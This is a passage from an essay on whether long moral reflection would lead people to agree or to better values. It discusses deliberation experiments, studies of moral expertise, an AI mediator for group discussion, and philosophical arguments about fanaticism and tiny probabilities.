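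Correcting factual errors can also end agreements. Suppose two neighbours oppose a wind farm, one because he thinks it will kill birds and the other because she wants the hills left as they are. When a survey finds that the birds will be safe, he changes sides, revealing a moral difference that his false belief had concealed. Nobody knows whether hidden disagreements like this are more common than false ones like the dispute over euthanasia. Correcting errors also favours some views over others. If inquiry settled whether God exists, either believers or atheists would lose a large part of their moral case.

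People can also restrict what they ask. Politicians usually choose advisers who share their outlook, and ask them how to put it into practice. Someone with a superhumanly able adviser might likewise tell it to assume that her religion is true or that her nation matters above all else. Others might hear the unrestricted answer and ignore it. Forethought gives the example of a man buying his partner a birthday present. He may suspect that after years of ethical reflection he would see no justification for favouring his partner over a stranger, and buy the present anyway. Hearing his wiser self's reasoning might not help, just as a Sumerian priest of 2500 BCE would not quickly understand an explanation of online privacy.

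Economic growth might strengthen the motive to do good. Once people have satisfied most of their selfish wants, giving away another million dollars may satisfy them more than spending it on themselves. Forethought accepts that this will probably increase the share of resources spent on others, but doubts that such spending will dominate. Billionaires hold about $16 trillion, which yields $800 billion a year at a 5 per cent return, and they give away about $50 billion a year, or 6 per cent of that income. Selfish wants may also have no limit, since someone could collect galaxies as other people collect coins.

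### If there is a moral truth, and if there isn't

Forethought's main argument against WAM-convergence has two parts, one assuming moral realism and the other anti-realism. If realism is true, there are moral facts that people who reflect could converge on. But those facts may not be close to what people already want, and Forethought expects the correct view to strike most people as weird or even alien. People might then fail to act on it, whether or not moral beliefs always motivate. Internalists hold that a sincere moral belief always brings some motivation. If they are right, people who suspect that morality is very demanding have a reason to avoid finding out. Externalists deny this, and if they are right, people might all learn the truth and not care. People already respond to appeals for charity in both ways, with some avoiding them and others accepting them without giving anything.

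Huemer's history suggests a partial answer to the objection that reflection could lead to alien conclusions. A medieval magistrate who boiled forgers alive would have found the abolition of all capital punishment absurd, but his successors in several countries reached it by steps that each seemed reasonable at the time. The objection is therefore stronger against rapid persuasion than against centuries of gradual change. The strength of this answer depends on how much of the past change came from argument rather than from victims who could fight back.

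If anti-realism is true, Forethought sees even less reason to expect agreement. The simplest kind of subjectivist thinks one outcome is better than another if and only if she prefers it. For her, accurate convergence would mean that everyone comes to share her present preferences, which is unlikely. A more sophisticated subjectivist instead judges outcomes by her idealised values, the ones she would hold after careful, fully informed thought. People could then converge if their idealised values matched.

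But a complete moral view contains many free parameters, which are questions that neither logic nor evidence can settle. Two utilitarians who wanted to fill the future with pleasure would still have to agree on what pleasure is, which physical structures produce it most efficiently and which possible experiences are best. People who also value beauty would have to agree on how to weigh it against wellbeing, and on whether the tenth beautiful planet adds as much as the first. Suppose human beings are alike enough that any two of them have a 90 per cent chance of agreeing on each question, and that agreement on one question is independent of agreement on the others. Their chance of agreeing on all of ten questions is then about 35 per cent, and on all of fifty about 0.5 per cent.

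This is why Forethought rejects the common middle position that humans would converge with one another but not with aliens or AI systems. A shared human nature may make people's values roughly similar, but rough similarity isn't enough if small differences in values lead to very different ideal futures. Exact agreement would require something that could persuade any reasoner, such as an argument much stronger than its rivals, or an experience so good that anyone who has it comes to believe it is good. Anything that could do this would probably persuade aliens too.

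The conclusion depends heavily on the assumption that people who hold each view can get most of what they want only in a narrow range of futures. This assumption fits a linear view, but a community that mainly wants to be left alone could disagree with the rest of humanity on forty of the fifty questions and still get nearly everything it wants.

### One person, several idealised selves

Convergence between people is doubtful partly because even one person's reflection may not have a single result. Suppose a novice monk must decide whether to spend a year in the city before he takes his vows. If he goes, he will come to love city life, and if he stays, he will come to love the monastery. Either way, he will approve of the change. Each later self knows the relevant facts and reasons without error, and each thinks the other has missed something. Giving him full information wouldn't solve this,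 because how he judges each experience depends on which he has first.

A realist can in principle say which later self is closer to the truth, but an anti-realist needs some other way to choose between procedures of reflection. She could choose one on the novice's behalf, but she has no independent truth to show that it is the right one. She could let him use whichever procedure he prefers now, but he may have no clear preference, or a careless one. And if she asks which procedure he would prefer after ideal reflection, she must already know what ideal reflection is.

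The novice must also decide how many of his convictions to leave open to revision. If he protects some from the start, such as the duty to keep promises, he will probably finish sooner and recognise the resulting values as his own. If he protects none, he may never finish, because he has no rule for deciding when he has heard enough arguments. He has to commit himself eventually, and the values he ends with may depend on when he does.

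He can still learn a lot from reflection. He may discover that he misunderstood the abbot's rule, or that he wanted to take vows mainly to annoy his father. But even after he corrects such mistakes, several sets of values may remain possible, with nothing to single out one as his real idealised values. If reflection can lead one man to such different values depending on how it goes, it would be surprising if it led all eight billion people to the same ones.

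### What follows for the sign

A failure of WAM-convergence would not by itself make reflection bad on any view. WAM-convergence is a condition for getting close to the best possible future, while the sign test is only about whether reflection improves on what would otherwise happen. If someone expects the future to achieve 1 per cent of what she values without reflection and 3 per cent with it, she should welcome reflection, even if 3 per cent is disappointing. Forethought has more hope that a minority will come to hold the correct view and trade with everyone else than that people will generally agree.

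Even if reflection doesn't lead people to the same values, adherents of a moral view can expect to gain from it if they expect to keep roughly their present share of influence while reflection corrects their mistakes or makes other people's conduct less objectionable to them. They can also gain if they expect to change their minds in ways they would endorse now, as a mother may want to be told if she is wrong about what her son needs. A person who cares about her present aims *de re* has less reason to welcome such a change, because she may see it as abandoning what she loved.

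Forethought uses a calculation to answer the argument that someone who expects no convergence should forget about reflection and seek power. Suppose she has a billionth of the world's power, and the future is on course to achieve a hundred-millionth of the value it would have if she held all the power. Multiplying her power by a hundred would raise that share of the value to a millionth, so a lifetime of effort would gain her about one part in a million. Suppose instead that values converge broadly, and that humanity will achieve 10 per cent of the possible value if it survives. She could then gain as much by raising the chance of survival by one in a hundred thousand, and Forethought thinks a dedicated person could do better than that. The comparison assumes that she cares equally about the two cases, although MacAskill says he would care more about what happens if values converge.

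A confident adherent may still have good reason to expect her view to lose followers. Let c be her confidence that the view is correct, p the probability that someone who reflects well will accept it if it is correct, and q the probability that he will accept it if it isn't. After reflection, she should expect it to have this share of the population:

expected share = cp + (1 − c)q

If c is 90 per cent, p is 80 per cent and q is 20 per cent, she should expect her view to have a share of 74 per cent. She should therefore expect it to gain followers if 40 per cent of people hold it now, but to lose them if 90 per cent do, even though she is confident in the view and thinks well of reflection. Complete certainty would raise the expected share only to 80 per cent. A view that loses followers in this way owes some of its current popularity to upbringing, habit or pressure, and the loss is no reason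 to think it false.

If she instead predicts that most people who reflect well will reject her view, her prediction is inconsistent with the numbers above, and she must lower either her confidence in the view or her opinion of reflection. If she keeps her opinion of reflection and learns that one careful person has rejected the view, her confidence should fall from 90 per cent to about 69 per cent. A second, independent rejection should reduce it to 36 per cent. But people who reflect together influence one another, so a hundred rejections from one philosophy department may be only slightly stronger evidence than one.

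She may instead decide that p and q are equal, meaning that reflective people are no more likely to accept her view if it is correct than if it isn't. Their rejection is then no evidence either way. This can be reasonable, for example if she thinks that only those who practise her faith can see that it is true. But defenders of almost any view that reflective people reject could make the same excuse, so she needs evidence other than the rejections themselves that p and q are equal.

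An anti-realist has less reason to doubt her values when other people change theirs. If her neighbour reflects and gives up the values they shared, she learns about herself only to the extent that they are alike. She can therefore expect her values to become less common everywhere without having any reason to doubt them, and this may be a real loss for her. Evidence that she would give them up herself, after a kind of reflection she trusts, should trouble her more.

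## What experiments on moral discussion show

Researchers have measured how people's opinions change after an hour or a weekend of discussion. Because nobody has observed a society reflecting for centuries, these measurements are the most direct evidence available on the premise that reflection moves people towards what each moral view approves.

### A weekend in Dallas

In September 2019, 523 American registered voters spent a long weekend in Dallas discussing immigration, the economy, health care, the environment and foreign policy. The event, America in One Room, was a Deliberative Poll, in which a random sample of the public answers a questionnaire, discusses the issues under good conditions, and then answers the questionnaire again. *Is Deliberation an Antidote to Extreme Partisan Polarization?* (Fishkin, Siu and colleagues, 2021) compared the participants with 844 voters who answered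 the same questions but did not attend.

Participants received briefing papers that gave the strongest arguments for and against each proposal, and experts with opposing outlooks had checked these papers. The organisers randomly assigned participants to groups of about 13, where trained moderators tried to cover both sides. Each group also chose questions to put to panels of experts who disagreed with one another. Nobody voted or had to reach a joint decision. At the end, each participant privately rated every proposal from 0 (strongly oppose) to 10 (strongly favour).

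Republicans and Democrats started out extremely polarized on 26 of the 47 proposals. This means that at least 15 per cent of Republicans were at one end of the scale, at least 15 per cent of Democrats were at the other, and most of each party leaned toward its own end. After the weekend, the parties' average positions were closer on 22 of the 26, and Fishkin and colleagues count 19 of these changes as statistically significant. On the 21 less polarized proposals, the parties moved significantly closer on only five.

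The parties often moved in the same direction rather than towards each other. Republican support for admitting fewer refugees fell from 65 to 34 per cent, while Democratic opposition rose from 58 to 75 per cent. The gap narrowed because the Republicans moved further. On economic questions, the Democrats often moved towards the Republican position. Their support for a government-funded bond for every newborn child fell from 62 to 21 per cent, partly because they worried about the national debt.

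People also came to dislike their opponents less. On a "feeling thermometer", where higher numbers mean warmer feelings, Democrats' average rating of Republicans rose from 19 to 33, and Republicans' rating of Democrats rose from 20 to 35. The ratings hardly changed among the voters who stayed at home.

Participants who had started at 0 or 10 moved closer to their counterparts at the opposite extreme on all 26 proposals. Some movement was inevitable, since a person at 10 can only stay there or move down, but they moved significantly more than equally extreme people in the comparison group. Persuasion's *Deliberation Can Save Democracy* reports 26 out of 26 as the overall result, but that figure applies only to participants who started at the extremes.

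### What lasted

Most of the change in policy opinions faded. Fishkin, Bolotnyy and colleagues (2024), in *Can Deliberation Have Lasting Effects?*, questioned both groups again ten months later, during a bitter presidential campaign. They averaged each person's answers on the 26 polarized proposals into one score, from most liberal to most conservative. The participants had moved much of the way back to their original scores, and the remaining effect disappeared when they were compared with the people who had stayed at home. A later Deliberative Poll on democratic reform had a similar result. Republican support for online voter registration rose from 30 to 48 per cent over the weekend, but fell to 38 per cent three months later.

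Participants' votes, however, still differed from the comparison group's after a year. Just before the 2020 election, Joe Biden led Donald Trump by 28.2 percentage points among participants and by 3.8 points in the comparison group. Fishkin and colleagues attribute this to greater political engagement, which they think makes people more likely to vote according to their policy views. This explanation is a little puzzling, because those opinions had largely faded three months earlier. The comparison also assumes that the two groups were otherwise alike, but people willing to spend a weekend in Dallas discussing policy may differ from people who aren't.

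Fishkin and colleagues say their optimism about this result isn't partisan, because the parties' positions could easily be reversed in another election. That is a fair point about civic life, but a Republican could accept that the weekend made people better citizens and still think it did harm, because it seems to have lost her candidate votes.

### Why other groups become more extreme

*What Happened on Deliberation Day?* (Schkade, Sunstein and Hastie, 2007) reports an experiment in Colorado that had the opposite result. Sixty-three people from Boulder, a mostly liberal city, and Colorado Springs, a mostly conservative one, discussed global warming, affirmative action and same-sex civil unions with people from their own city. The liberals became more liberal on all three issues, and the conservatives became more conservative.

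Discussion tends to push a group further in the direction its members already leaned, which the legal scholar Cass Sunstein calls the law of group polarization. One cause is that members mostly hear arguments for the side they already favour. Suppose six neighbours mildly oppose a bypass, each for a different reason. After they talk, each has heard five new objections and perhaps no arguments in favour, so even a fair-minded neighbour will probably oppose it more strongly. The other cause is social comparison. A man who learns that his neighbours dislike the bypass more than he does may move towards their view because he wants their approval.

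The Dallas event was designed to weaken both causes. The briefing papers and moderators supplied the missing arguments, and the private questionnaire gave participants less reason to conform. But the Dallas and Colorado events differed in so many ways that comparing them cannot show which difference mattered most.

Two experiments in Finland come closer to separating the effects of these features. In 2012, Grönlund, Herne and Setälä had citizens discuss immigration in either like-minded or mixed groups, all with balanced information, a moderator and rules for discussion. People with anti-immigrant attitudes became more tolerant even when they talked only to one another, and the like-minded groups learned about as much as the mixed ones. In the other experiment, 187 Finnish speakers discussed the status of the Swedish language in like-minded groups. Groups without rules or a facilitator tended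 to become more extreme, and those with both were less prone to this.

Rules and moderation therefore seem to matter more than mixed membership, at least on these questions. Information by itself has little effect. Fishkin and colleagues note that few people changed their minds when earlier Deliberative Polls tested the briefing materials without the discussion.

Discussion can also moderate people when their own money is at stake. *Deliberation and Polarization* describes an experiment in which 216 people divided real money between themselves and a local refugee organisation. Some groups were like-minded and others mixed, and some had to decide unanimously while others took the median proposal. Discussion consistently moved the allocations towards what the experimenters had defined as fair.

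A group can shift for reasons other than like-mindedness. In *Deliberating About Dollars*, Schkade, Sunstein and Kahneman (2000) studied more than 500 mock juries with over 3,000 members in total. The juries systematically awarded more in damages than their median member had favoured before the discussion. The researchers propose that this happens because of a "rhetorical asymmetry", in which arguments for a higher award are more persuasive than arguments for a lower one.

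If moral discussion has similar asymmetries, a view could lose ground because its case is hard to make in a group. A traditionalist who thinks a custom contains wisdom nobody can fully state would expect to lose this way. The Dallas discussions of immigration may be another example. Many participants talked about relatives or acquaintances who were in the country illegally. It is easy to tell a story about a cousin facing deportation, but someone who thinks high immigration slowly weakens a country's institutions has no single person to describe. The stories didn't necessarily mislead anyone, since they may have been what the other participants had failed to consider.

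### Do trained reasoners do better?

Most participants in these experiments had little practice in moral argument. If training made people's moral judgements more reliable, philosophers should be harder to sway with irrelevant details.

For *Expertise in Moral Reasoning?* (2012), Eric Schwitzgebel and Fiery Cushman gave professional philosophers and two comparison groups pairs of imaginary cases. In one pair, a runaway trolley will kill five people unless someone intervenes. The person can save them in one case by diverting the trolley onto a track where it will kill one person, and in the other by pushing a man into its path. The order in which people read such cases affected the philosophers' judgements about as much as everyone else's. The order also affected which general principles the philosophers later endorsed.

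In a 2015 experiment, Schwitzgebel and Cushman made some participants pause and encouraged them to think about other versions of the case or other ways of describing it. This didn't reduce the effect that the order and wording of the cases had on their judgments. Philosophers who said they were experts on the issue, or already had a stable opinion about it, were no less affected.

On almost every moral view, the right answer doesn't depend on which question came first, so these shifts are not progress. They also make it more likely that the conclusions of a long reflection would depend on how it happened to begin. But spending a few minutes on a questionnaire is not much like philosophical work. A philosopher who writes a book about the trolley problem will consider the cases in many orders, and her critics will point out some of her mistakes.

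Moral expertise also seems to have little effect on conduct. In *The Moral Behavior of Ethics Professors* (2014), Schwitzgebel and Joshua Rust surveyed American professors about matters such as voting, giving to charity and phoning their mothers, and checked some of the answers against direct evidence. Ethicists behaved no better on the whole than other professors. About 60 per cent of ethicists thought it morally bad to eat the meat of mammals regularly, compared with 19 per cent of professors outside philosophy. The difference in what they ate was much smaller, with 37 per cent of the ethicists and 45 per cent of the professors outside philosophy having eaten such meat at their last evening meal. This fits Forethought's worry that people may learn what is right without being moved to do it.

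A class on the ethics of eating meat had a clearer effect. In *Do Ethics Classes Influence Student Behavior?* (2020), Schwitzgebel, Bradford Cokelet and Peter Singer assigned 1,332 university students to study the ethics of either eating meat or giving to charity. Each student read a philosophical article, joined a 50-minute discussion and could watch a video. Afterwards, 43 per cent of the meat group agreed that eating factory-farmed meat is unethical, compared with 29 per cent of the others.

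The researchers also obtained 13,642 receipts from campus restaurants for 495 of the students. Before the class, 52 per cent of purchases of at least $4.99 in each group contained meat. Afterwards the share was 45 per cent in the meat group and still 52 per cent in the charity group. In a second experiment, published in 2021, the share of purchases containing meat fell from 51 to 42 per cent among students who took the class and stayed constant among students who didn't.

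This is unusually good evidence because it comes from receipts rather than people's reports of what they bought. But it concerns persuasion more than open reflection, since the article on meat defended vegetarianism. A class that read an equally good defence of eating meat might have changed its purchases less or not at all. The result shows that a moral argument can change behaviour, which the study of ethics professors had left in doubt, but it doesn't show what students would decide if they heard both sides.

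### Software as mediator

Bringing people together in a hotel for a weekend is expensive, so advocates of deliberation hope that software will let far more people take part. In *AI Can Help Humans Find Common Ground in Democratic Deliberation* (2024), Michael Henry Tessler and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested an AI mediator they called the Habermas Machine. It is named after Jürgen Habermas, the German philosopher who based democratic legitimacy on open and equal discussion.

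Each member of a small group writes an opinion on a question of British public policy. A language model drafts several statements that might express the group's common ground, and another model predicts how each member would rank them. The system treats these predicted rankings as votes to choose a statement. The members criticise it, and the system revises it in response.

The experiments involved 5,734 people. Participants preferred the machine's statements to those of human mediators 56 per cent of the time and rated them clearer and less biased. Their opinions also tended to converge, and the result held in a virtual citizens' assembly representative of the British population.

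But the members of a group never talked to one another, and the machine chose statements for their predicted popularity. A vague statement can be popular because it avoids the disagreement. Two people who disagree about assisted dying might both endorse the sentence "the law should treat dying people with compassion", although one thinks compassion requires a lethal prescription and the other thinks it forbids one. Convergence in the members' separate opinions is better evidence that they changed their minds, but they could have done so because they learned what the majority thinks or because they heard a good argument.

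Fishkin's research group gives software a smaller role. *The Challenge of Scaling Deliberation* describes an online Deliberative Poll on climate and energy in 2021, with 962 participants and a comparison group of 661. The participants met by video in 104 small groups, each run by an automated moderator. It limited each speaker to 45 seconds at a time, prompted people who had said little and intervened when someone was uncivil. It also let the members decide, by poll, whether they had covered the arguments for and against a proposal.

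Participants' opinions changed significantly on 66 of 72 questions, mostly towards doing more about climate change. Majorities of Republicans came to support serious action to reduce greenhouse gases, and Democrats became more favourable to new nuclear power plants. Participants rated the platform at least as highly as people in other projects had rated human moderators. But the comparison group had no discussion, so the experiment can't separate the automated moderator's effect from that of the rest of the event. Bias in AI assistants is a separate problem, because a mediator that drafts a group's conclusions has more opportunity to slant them than one that keeps time.

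### Agreement and improvement

All of these experiments measure whether people's opinions or behaviour changed, and many also measure whether people came to agree, but none measures whether the changes were moral improvements. In principle, one could test this by comparing a person's opinion after discussion with the opinion her idealised values would support, but nobody can observe those values.

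Greater agreement is a poor measure of improvement. Suppose a mill owner wants children to work 12 hours a day and a reformer wants them not to work at all. If a discussion brings both to favour six hours, the reformer should think it has made the owner's opinion better and her own worse. *What drives the polarisation and moderation of opinions?* (Lindell, Bächtiger and colleagues, 2017) likewise rejects the usual assumption that moderation is desirable and polarization suspicious. Its Finnish experiment on immigration found that participants who became more extreme did not differ in their social, cognitive or emotional profiles from those who became more moderate.

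The experiments also cover only a small part of what civilizational reflection would involve. Most concern ordinary policy, such as the minimum wage, rather than whether God exists or whether it would be good to create trillions of happy people. They last from minutes to days, and researchers rarely follow the participants for more than a year. If the effect of a weekend's discussion on opinions fades within ten months because people go back to their old friends and news sources, a society that kept discussing its values might keep more of the change. Its views might also change in ways that a weekend experiment could not reveal.

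Within these limits, the evidence gives some support to the premise that reflection moves people towards what each view approves, if that premise is about how people treat those they disagree with. The feeling-thermometer ratings from Dallas suggest that a well-run discussion makes even people with extreme opinions dislike their opponents less, though the ratings measure feelings, not conduct.

The evidence supports the premise less well when a view depends on people holding one particular opinion. In Dallas, discussion made people more willing to admit refugees and less willing to pay for some ambitious redistributive programmes. Someone who had wanted fewer refugees or more redistribution could therefore consider part of the weekend's effect bad by their earlier standards. The opponent of immigration also has some reason to expect that more discussion of this kind would work against her,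 because in Finland it made people who shared her view more tolerant too.

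## Whether longer moral reasoning leads to extreme conclusions

Reflection might be biased toward some moral views even if everyone hears balanced arguments and nobody feels pressure to conform. Explicit argument seems to favor theories that are simple, general and demanding, such as utilitarianism. Common-sense morality is harder to defend in explicit argument because it has many exceptions and gives special weight to family, friends and promises. A society that argued about ethics for centuries might drift away from it for that reason alone.

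This worry combines three claims. The first is that reasoning makes people's views more systematic, so that a few principles cover many cases. The second is that it makes their views more extreme, meaning further from what most people accept. The third is that it makes people fanatical, meaning they would give up any certain good for a tiny chance of a large enough one. These traits don't always occur together. A magistrate who applies the same few rules to every petty theft is systematic without being extreme, and a pacifist who would not fight even an invader is extreme but may have no interest in such gambles.

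### Why consistency favours simple principles

Suppose a man would ruin a £200 coat to pull a stranger's child out of a canal, but thinks he has no duty to send £200 to a clinic abroad that would use it to save a child. A friend asks him what the difference is. If he says distance, she asks whether he could ignore a child he saw drowning on a video feed if paying £200 to open a lock gate would save the child. If he says that other people could pay for the clinic, she asks whether he could walk past the child in the canal because other people were standing idle on the bank.

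His conviction about the canal fits a simple rule: help when he would lose little by it. He can't find a rule for his conviction about the clinic, which rests on a mixture of distance, custom and doubt. If he assumes that any conviction he can't explain is a prejudice, he will give that one up. If he does this in many cases, he will keep only the convictions that fit a simple rule. The rule is also demanding, because after he sends £200, there is another child he could help with another £200.

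Consistency doesn't require this result. He could instead decide that it's permissible to leave the child in the canal, or he could keep both convictions and admit that he can't explain them. Whether he reaches the extreme conclusion depends on which convictions he holds most firmly and how much an unexplained exception bothers him.

### From modest premises to fanaticism

Suppose an official can either save 1,000 lives for certain or take a one in a trillion chance of saving 10²⁰ lives. The expected number of lives saved by the gamble is 10²⁰ ÷ 10¹², or a hundred million. If she maximises expected lives saved, she must gamble, even though she will almost certainly save nobody.

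She would not avoid fanaticism just by deciding that maximising expected value is a mistake. *In Defense of Fanaticism* (Wilkinson, 2022) and *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values* (Beckstead and Thomas, 2023) show that much weaker premises lead to it too. One premise is that a large enough increase in the number of lives saved always makes up for a slightly lower chance of success. The other is transitivity, which says that if A is better than B and B is better than C, then A is better than C.

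Suppose someone offers the official a series of trades. Each trade multiplies the lives at stake by ten but cuts the chance of saving them by 1 per cent of its current level.

| Trades accepted | Lives saved if the gamble succeeds | Chance of success |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,000 | 1 |
| 1 | 10,000 | 0.99 |
| 10 | 10¹³ | 0.90 |
| 100 | 10¹⁰³ | 0.37 |
| 1,000 | 10¹⁰⁰³ | 0.00004 |
| 2,750 | 10²⁷⁵³ | just under 10⁻¹² |

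Each trade looks like an improvement, so by transitivity the last gamble is better than saving 1,000 people for certain. The argument shows that some number of lives would be enough, however small the chance, but it doesn't show that 10²⁰ would be. To reach only 10²⁰ in 2,750 trades, she would have to accept a 1 per cent cut in the chance for about 1.4 per cent more lives each time, and a cautious person could refuse.

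### The cost of refusing

The official could deny transitivity and say that each gamble is better than the one before, but the last is not better than the first. She might then pay a little for each trade and pay again to return to the first gamble. Beckstead and Thomas don't rule this option out but are not inclined to accept it.

She could instead refuse one of the trades, which Beckstead and Thomas call timidity. They illustrate the problem with this using a rescue machine that will save 1,000 lives if a raffle ticket with a 10 per cent chance wins. An engineer offers to make the machine save 10,000 lives if the ticket wins, but with a 1 per cent risk of a fault, in which case it will save 999. This is plainly an improvement. With the next modification, it saves 100,000 lives normally and 998 if the fault occurs. After a thousand modifications, it saves 10¹⁰⁰³ lives normally and nobody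 if the fault occurs. The chance of saving anyone has fallen from 10 per cent to 9.9 per cent. Anyone who thinks that no number of lives could make up for this fall must object to one of the modifications, even though each loses at most one life, and only in the unlikely event of a fault.

Wilkinson argues that people who reject fanaticism must also either rank some gambles differently when every outcome is multiplied by the same number, or treat two almost identical probabilities as if they were vastly different. For example, someone might prefer a 50 per cent chance of saving ten people to saving two for certain, but prefer saving two trillion for certain to a 50 per cent chance of saving ten trillion. This would be sensible with apples, which matter less to people who already have plenty, but it is harder to defend if every life matters equally.

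Accepting fanaticism also causes problems. Beckstead and Thomas imagine descendants who have reached the limits of technology and are almost sure that nobody can achieve an infinite good. They could build a utopia, but if they were fanatical they would probably devote nearly all their resources to an endless search for the infinite good. Another problem is the St Petersburg gamble, which offers a 1/2 chance of 2 units of value, a 1/4 chance of 4, a 1/8 chance of 8, and so on forever. Each possible prize adds one unit to the expected value, so the total is infinite. Someone who maximises expected value would therefore give up whatever she won for another go.

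Wilkinson admits that he shares the intuition against fanaticism, but he thinks it deserves little weight because people judge small probabilities badly. He cites research in which jurors were as likely to convict on fingerprint evidence with a 1 in 100 chance of a false match as on evidence with a 1 in 1,000,000 chance. In another study, many people considered an operation with a 1 per cent risk of permanent harm no worse than a safe one. These findings are good reason to distrust quick judgements about small risks, but less reason to overrule someone who understands the arithmetic and still thinks the gamble is wrong.

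Long reasoning by trained philosophers has so far produced a paradox rather than general acceptance of fanaticism. Wilkinson names only a few defenders of fanatical verdicts, including Blaise Pascal and Derek Parfit, and says that many others reject them. The dispute continues. Russell (2021), in *On Two Arguments for Fanaticism*, examined two of the main arguments, and Wilkinson, in *Egyptology and Fanaticism*, has since defended one of them against Russell's objections.

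### Ways to stop the slide

One way to avoid fanaticism is to put an upper limit on value. Suppose that a world with n good lives has the value n ÷ (n + 1,000,000), which approaches 1 as n grows but never reaches it. Starting from an empty world, adding 1,000 good lives for certain is worth about 0.001. Adding 10²⁰ is worth almost exactly 1, so a one in a trillion chance of adding them is worth about 10⁻¹², roughly a billionth as much as the certain 1,000.

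But if a trillion good lives exist in distant galaxies, the same 1,000 lives add only about 10⁻¹⁵, a trillionth as much as before. It seems absurd that helping people here would matter less because of what happened somewhere nobody can affect. Wilkinson calls this the Egyptology Objection, because someone might have to study ancient Egypt before deciding whom to help. Beckstead and Thomas also find a limit on badness especially hard to believe, since further years of suffering don't seem to become less bad. A limit on value is therefore less attractive on suffering-focused views.

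Another option is to ignore outcomes with a probability below some threshold, such as one in a billion. The verdict then depends on how finely a person describes the outcomes. She may have a 50 per cent chance of ten more happy years, but each exact way those years could go is very unlikely, and she can't ignore them all. Beckstead and Thomas suggest a better version, which ignores only the best and worst extremes of a gamble, except to break ties. This version doesn't depend on how finely outcomes are described, but it is still a form of timidity, so the raffle counts against it.

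The philosopher Bradley Monton defends ignoring tiny probabilities on the ground that people live only once, and so make too few choices for unlikely gambles to average out. Wilkinson replies that many people make moral choices, and across all of them even very unlikely gambles will eventually succeed. His reply holds only if the gambles are independent. In his main example, a donor can spend $2,000 either on bednets that will certainly save one life or on research that might allow blissful minds to run on an exotic form of matter in the far future. The research can succeed only if the universe has the right structure, so if it doesn't, the gamble fails for every donor who made it.

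Reflective equilibrium is a more general safeguard against extreme conclusions. A person using this method adjusts her principles to fit her judgements about cases, and her judgements to fit her principles, until they agree. She can treat firm convictions as data that a good theory must explain. If she is more confident that the final gamble is wrong than that every trade is an improvement, she may conclude that at least one trade is bad, even if she can't say which.

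How well this works depends on how much she values simplicity. Suppose a simple theory fits 16 of her 20 firmest convictions, and a theory with four exceptions fits all 20. If she deducts half a point for each exception, the complicated theory wins 18 to 16. If she deducts two points, it loses 12 to 16. Forethought counts the weight of intuitions against simplicity among the free parameters of ethics, so two careful people could reach different moralities by the same method. The method also preserves bad convictions, since a planter in 1750 might have been as sure of his right to own slaves as anyone is today that fanaticism is wrong.

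Moral uncertainty can lead a person to extreme conclusions, even though doubting every theory gives her a reason not to follow any of them to an extreme. This can happen even when no theory treats anything as infinitely good or bad. Beckstead and Thomas show that if an uncertain person maximises expected utility, and always follows the theories she takes seriously when they all agree, then she must be fanatical if even one of those theories is. Suppose she gives a weight of 0.99 to a theory on which value can't exceed 1, and 0.01 to a theory on which n lives are worth n. The first theory contributes at most 0.99 to the expected value, while the second contributes n ÷ 100, which has no limit. She could avoid this by following only the theory she thinks most likely, but then she might ignore a theory she gives a 49 per cent chance of being right.

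### Are reflective people more utilitarian?

Psychologists have tested a milder version of the worry with trolley cases and similar "sacrificial" dilemmas. They usually count approval of killing one person to save several as a utilitarian answer. *Reasoning Supports Utilitarian Resolutions to Moral Dilemmas Across Diverse Measures* (Patil, Zucchelli and colleagues, 2020) reports eight studies with 4,204 people, using questionnaires, reasoning tasks and measurements of brain anatomy. People who reasoned more or better gave more utilitarian answers. They were no less averse to harming people, according to a statistical method that separates this aversion from concern for the greater good. This counts against the suspicion that good reasoners give utilitarian answers merely because harming people bothers them less.

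However, permitting a sacrifice is very different from requiring it. *Intellectually Rigorous but Morally Tolerant* (Gouiran and Cova, 2024) cites earlier studies that used the Cognitive Reflection Test, whose questions have tempting wrong answers. High scorers were somewhat more likely to call the sacrifice permissible but optional (correlations of 0.17 and 0.29), but no more likely to call it required, as a strict utilitarian would.

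Gouiran and Cova propose that reflective people give more utilitarian answers because they are more lenient. In two studies, with 455 and 428 participants, people with a more reflective style judged minor wrongs less harshly, and this leniency statistically accounted for the link between reflection and utilitarian answers. Reflective people are also less likely to condemn someone who keeps his fortune instead of giving it to charity. If reflection led people towards demanding moral theories, we would expect them to condemn him more.

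Sacrificial dilemmas also leave out much of utilitarianism. Patil and colleagues acknowledge that their studies didn't directly test impartial beneficence, the idea that people should help strangers as much as they can, giving no special weight to themselves or their families. In *Sidetracked by trolleys*, Kahane (2015) argues that ordinary moral notions explain most of the answers that psychologists call utilitarian.

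The kind of reflection matters as well. Byrd and Conway (2019), in *Not All Who Ponder Count Costs*, found that people who did well on arithmetical puzzles were more inclined to weigh costs and benefits but no less inclined to respect moral rules. People who did well on logical puzzles were more inclined to do both. Reflection also includes carefully working out what a moral rule implies, as a rights theorist might.

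All these findings are correlations between people's habits of thought and their answers, so they don't show that reflection changes anyone's mind. Experiments that try to make people reflect more or less have given mixed results. *Thinking About Reasons for One's Choices Increases Sensitivity to Moral Norms* (Ng, Luke and Gawronski) found that people who thought about their reasons gave more weight to moral rules, though the experimenters didn't control which reasons they considered. *Reflection-Philosophy Order Effects and Correlations Across Samples* (Byrd, 2025) found that taking a reflection test first had no effect on people's answers to ten philosophical thought experiments. Answering the thought experiments first did improve their scores on the test, so philosophy may make people more reflective, as well as the reverse.

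On this evidence, reflection probably makes people more tolerant of unusual choices, but the studies show little sign that it makes them accept demanding duties. The studies didn't test for fanaticism, and their participants thought for minutes, whereas reaching fanaticism takes a long chain of argument.

### Wealth, AI advice and linear views

AI advisers could make such chains of reasoning much easier to follow. An assistant that can find every inconsistency in a person's moral opinions in an afternoon could push her towards simple principles far faster than arguments with friends would. It could just as easily help her state the complicated principle behind a conviction she had never managed to explain. Which it does depends on what she asks for and what its designers trained it to do.

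As Forethought argues, most spending could also come to serve linear views as people grow richer and satisfy their other wants. Suppose a woman cares about her own comfort and also, linearly, about creating happy lives. She spends up to £1 million a year on herself, beyond which she would rather put each extra pound towards happy lives. With an income of £800,000 she spends nothing on creating happy lives, but with an income of £1 billion she spends 99.9 per cent of it on them, even though her values are the same.

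If AI makes people millions of times richer, most spending could therefore go towards linear aims even if reflection converted nobody. Patience could have a similar effect, because people who care about the distant future as much as the present tend to save more. If two groups start with equal wealth, and the more patient group's wealth grows by 5 per cent a year while the other's grows by 3 per cent, the more patient group will own about 98 per cent of the total after 200 years. Forethought points out that patient people may have mistaken aims, and that this process may not have time to work if people make the most important decisions early. A linear view's success under these conditions would not be evidence that it had won the argument.

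### Who gains and who loses

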